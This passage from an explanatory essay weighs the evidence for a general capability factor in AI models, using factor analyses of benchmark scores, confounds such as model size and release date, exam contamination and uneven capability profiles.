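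### The general factor in AI models

Several researchers have repeated this analysis with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used 19 kinds of puzzle, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used ten standard benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used GDPval and three other benchmarks of professional or multi-step work, along with eight that are more academic.

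| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Those from Kearns and Zhu, for example, are shares of the variation that several factors explain together, not of all the variation. But one factor dominates in every study, and it appears stronger than in people. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between their tests.

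The correlations are strong partly because of the tests used. Many AI benchmarks have hundreds of questions, so luck affects the scores less than it does in a short test for people. Among Ilić and Gignac's six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also fairly similar, since all used text and none measured spatial ability. Even so, 0.63 is higher than the correlations between the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, which are 0.55 to 0.60.

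The large samples provide less independent evidence than their size suggests. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and point out that many are modified copies of a few originals. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed 85 per cent of them, partly for this reason.

Researchers also disagree about how many smaller factors there are. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), and another group found eight with different data. The number depends partly on the statistical rule for when to stop adding factors, and partly on which tests are included. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble a set of tests covering most of human intelligence.

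### Newer models improve at everything

The main reason for caution is that developers have been improving all these abilities at once. Mobile phone cameras and batteries have both improved since 2010, so across all phones released since then, those with better cameras also tend to have longer-lasting batteries. But different engineers work on the two, and among phones released in the same month, camera quality may be unrelated to battery life. Scores from AI models released over several years could likewise produce a general factor, even if no shared ability underlies them.

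One check is whether models that score higher than their release dates predict on one test also do so on others. Krakauer found that they do. After adjusting for release date, the largest component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between tests stayed positive. In Zhu's data, the share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the sample was small, so the true fall could be anywhere from nothing to about 33 points.

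Kearns adjusted for model size instead, because larger models tend to do better on every test. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as strong as in people. He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, partly because it split into several factors in his preferred statistical model. But that model also allowed for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale. A version that allowed for this but had no information about size split the factor in almost the same way, so size can't be the reason for the split.

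Adjusting for model size or date may also remove too much. If larger or newer models have more general ability, the adjustment subtracts some of that ability too. The adjusted figures may therefore understate the general factor, though the unadjusted ones probably overstate it.

Zhu tried to predict models' scores on work benchmarks. Release date and size accounted for 46 per cent of the differences between models, while a plain average of the other eleven tests accounted for 77 per cent. Those eleven included the remaining work benchmarks, which made the prediction easier. But the work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, and they did not form a separate factor. The models that are best at hard questions are mostly also the best at office tasks like those in GDPval. The tests did not include complete freelance projects, so Zhu's data can't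 show whether the pattern extends to them.

### One ability or many separate efforts

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two situations that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability underlies performance on all the tests, so improving it raises every score. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

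Epoch AI analysed models' scores on benchmarks created since 2023 and found that one component accounted for about half the variation. A second, much weaker component distinguished models that were good at multi-step computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. A colleague recognised this as a description of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, which had apparently not made its models exceptional at maths. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Hardy and colleagues similarly found that increasing a model's size could raise its score on one benchmark while lowering it on another.

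In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If each ability needed entirely separate work, we might expect a larger difference. But some of these benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model will score higher than a 2019 model on almost any test, which raises the correlations.

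### Examinations made for people

Professional exams, like the driving test, rely on abilities that go together in people, so GPT-4's early results attracted a lot of attention. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that the model had scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez later showed that the comparison group included many people who had failed the exam and were retaking it. He estimated that GPT-4 was near the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates overall and the 42nd on the essays. Researchers at Microsoft found that GPT-4 beat the pass mark of the American medical licensing exam by more than 20 points. Another Microsoft group built AGIEval, a benchmark of official papers such as university entrance and lawyers' qualifying exams. GPT-4 scored 95 per cent on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance test.

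Passing an exam means less if the machine has trained on similar papers. Suppose an exam has 100 questions with four options each, and 60 closely resemble questions from earlier years. A candidate who remembers every past answer and guesses the rest will score about 70. A candidate who understands the subject but has never seen a past paper might also score 70. If the examiners replace the familiar questions with new ones, the first candidate's score falls to about 25, while the second's stays the same. People revise from past papers too, but hardly anyone can memorise enough of them to avoid learning the subject. Kearns cites several studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed models' scores substantially.

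After Watson won at *Jeopardy* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that experts on human intelligence write a new set of tests for it, according to Ilić and Gignac. At the easier level, Watson's makers could add data and programs to prepare it, while at the harder level it would have to use what it already had. Ilić and Gignac think modern language models partly meet the harder condition, because developers are not supposed to train them on the benchmarks. But they leave open whether the general factor they found reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a system has acquired through training.

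Memory can't explain everything models do now, because AI has solved many mathematical problems that no one had solved before. These solutions are much better evidence of mathematical ability than any exam result, but they don't show whether a model that passes a medical exam could take a history from a frightened patient.

### High scores beside low ones

By late 2026, the best models had very different scores on different tests.

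| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level maths) | GPT-6 Astra | 98% |
| Business workflows | GPT-6 Astra | 69% |
| Freelance projects | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% |
| Freelance projects | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Controlling a simulated humanoid robot | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% |
| Passing as human in speech | Best of nine systems from 2025 | 31% |

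The maths score comes from OpenAI. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it reported the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields. The business and robot tests come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs benchmarks. The robot test has ten household and industrial tasks.

These results are consistent with the correlations, because a correlation compares models with one another. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 98 per cent in maths and 3, 10 and 21 per cent on freelance projects. The correlation is 0.99, yet every model scores far higher in maths than on freelance work. The general factor implies that the best model at one is probably the best at the other, but that model may still be bad at one or both.

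We can infer more from a person's test score than from a model's. If a school leaver is in the top tenth of her year at maths, she is probably above average at writing, and we know roughly how well an above-average school leaver writes. If a model is better at maths than most other models, it probably writes better than most of them too, but someone has to read its writing to find out whether it writes as well as a person.

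The percentages in the table also measure different things, so we can't tell how uneven a model's abilities are just by comparing 98 per cent in one row with 20.8 in another. Most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath Tier 4. They would also fail most of the freelance projects, since few people can do both architecture and animation. But nearly everyone passes as human in speech. The models are far better than an ordinary person at maths and, on the evidence from 2025, worse at sounding human.

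Some scores depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test with a persona prompt, but without it, its win rate fell by half and it failed. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. None of the factor analyses included a Turing test. If one did, the researchers would have to choose a prompt, and their choice could change how the models rank.

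### Missing generality or an unfamiliar profile

Critics can take this unevenness as evidence that models lack general intelligence. A person who could solve research problems in mathematics could almost certainly learn to put plates in a cupboard or check that a video was the right length. If a model can't, its mathematical ability may be like AlphaGo's ability at Go, impressive but confined to one area.

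Defenders can reply that people are uneven too. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and follow a bell curve, about one in six people in the top tenth for one are below average for the other. We are used to brilliant physicists who can't remember faces, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. On this view, a model's strengths and weaknesses surprise us mainly because they differ from the ones we are used to in people.

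Haznitrama and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. In one of their tests, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens without needlessly reopening any. Eleven people did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had this record but often used it badly, especially when it came as an image. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1 when the researchers added a text description containing no new information. Format also affected people, who got about 81 per cent of a set of pattern puzzles right as pictures but only about 44 per cent of similar puzzles written as strings of characters.

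That shows both profiles are uneven, but not that the gaps are equally serious. A person who finds the written puzzles hard can draw them. A model with general intelligence should likewise be able to turn a picture into text when that would help, without needing a researcher to do it.

Measuring how much practice a model needs to overcome a weakness could help decide between the two views. Artificial Analysis gives each model some practice episodes before its robot test. If a failing model became competent after about as much practice as a person would need, its earlier failure would look like inexperience. If it needed a million examples, and another million for a slightly different robot, that would support the critics.

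Developers could also train a copy of a model on one subject, such as mathematics, and test it before and after on unrelated work, such as editing video or planning a funeral. If the unrelated work improved too, that would suggest a shared ability. If only the maths improved, the general factor would look more like the result of many separate training efforts. They would have to publish the cases where nothing else improved, as well as the successes.

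Epoch AI suggests that outsiders could try a version of this by giving a new and unusual test to models released within a few months of one another and checking whether the usual leaders still come first. It sees two obstacles. Nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on, so outsiders can't easily tell which tests are unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also tend to get more attention, so the well-known tests may be misleading.

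The way AI's weaknesses disappear is only limited evidence of a growing general ability. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI performed over 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found that AI was improving gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. A growing general ability would produce this pattern, but so would companies buying training data for every kind of office work at once. Stronger evidence would be models becoming good at a job for which nobody had collected data.
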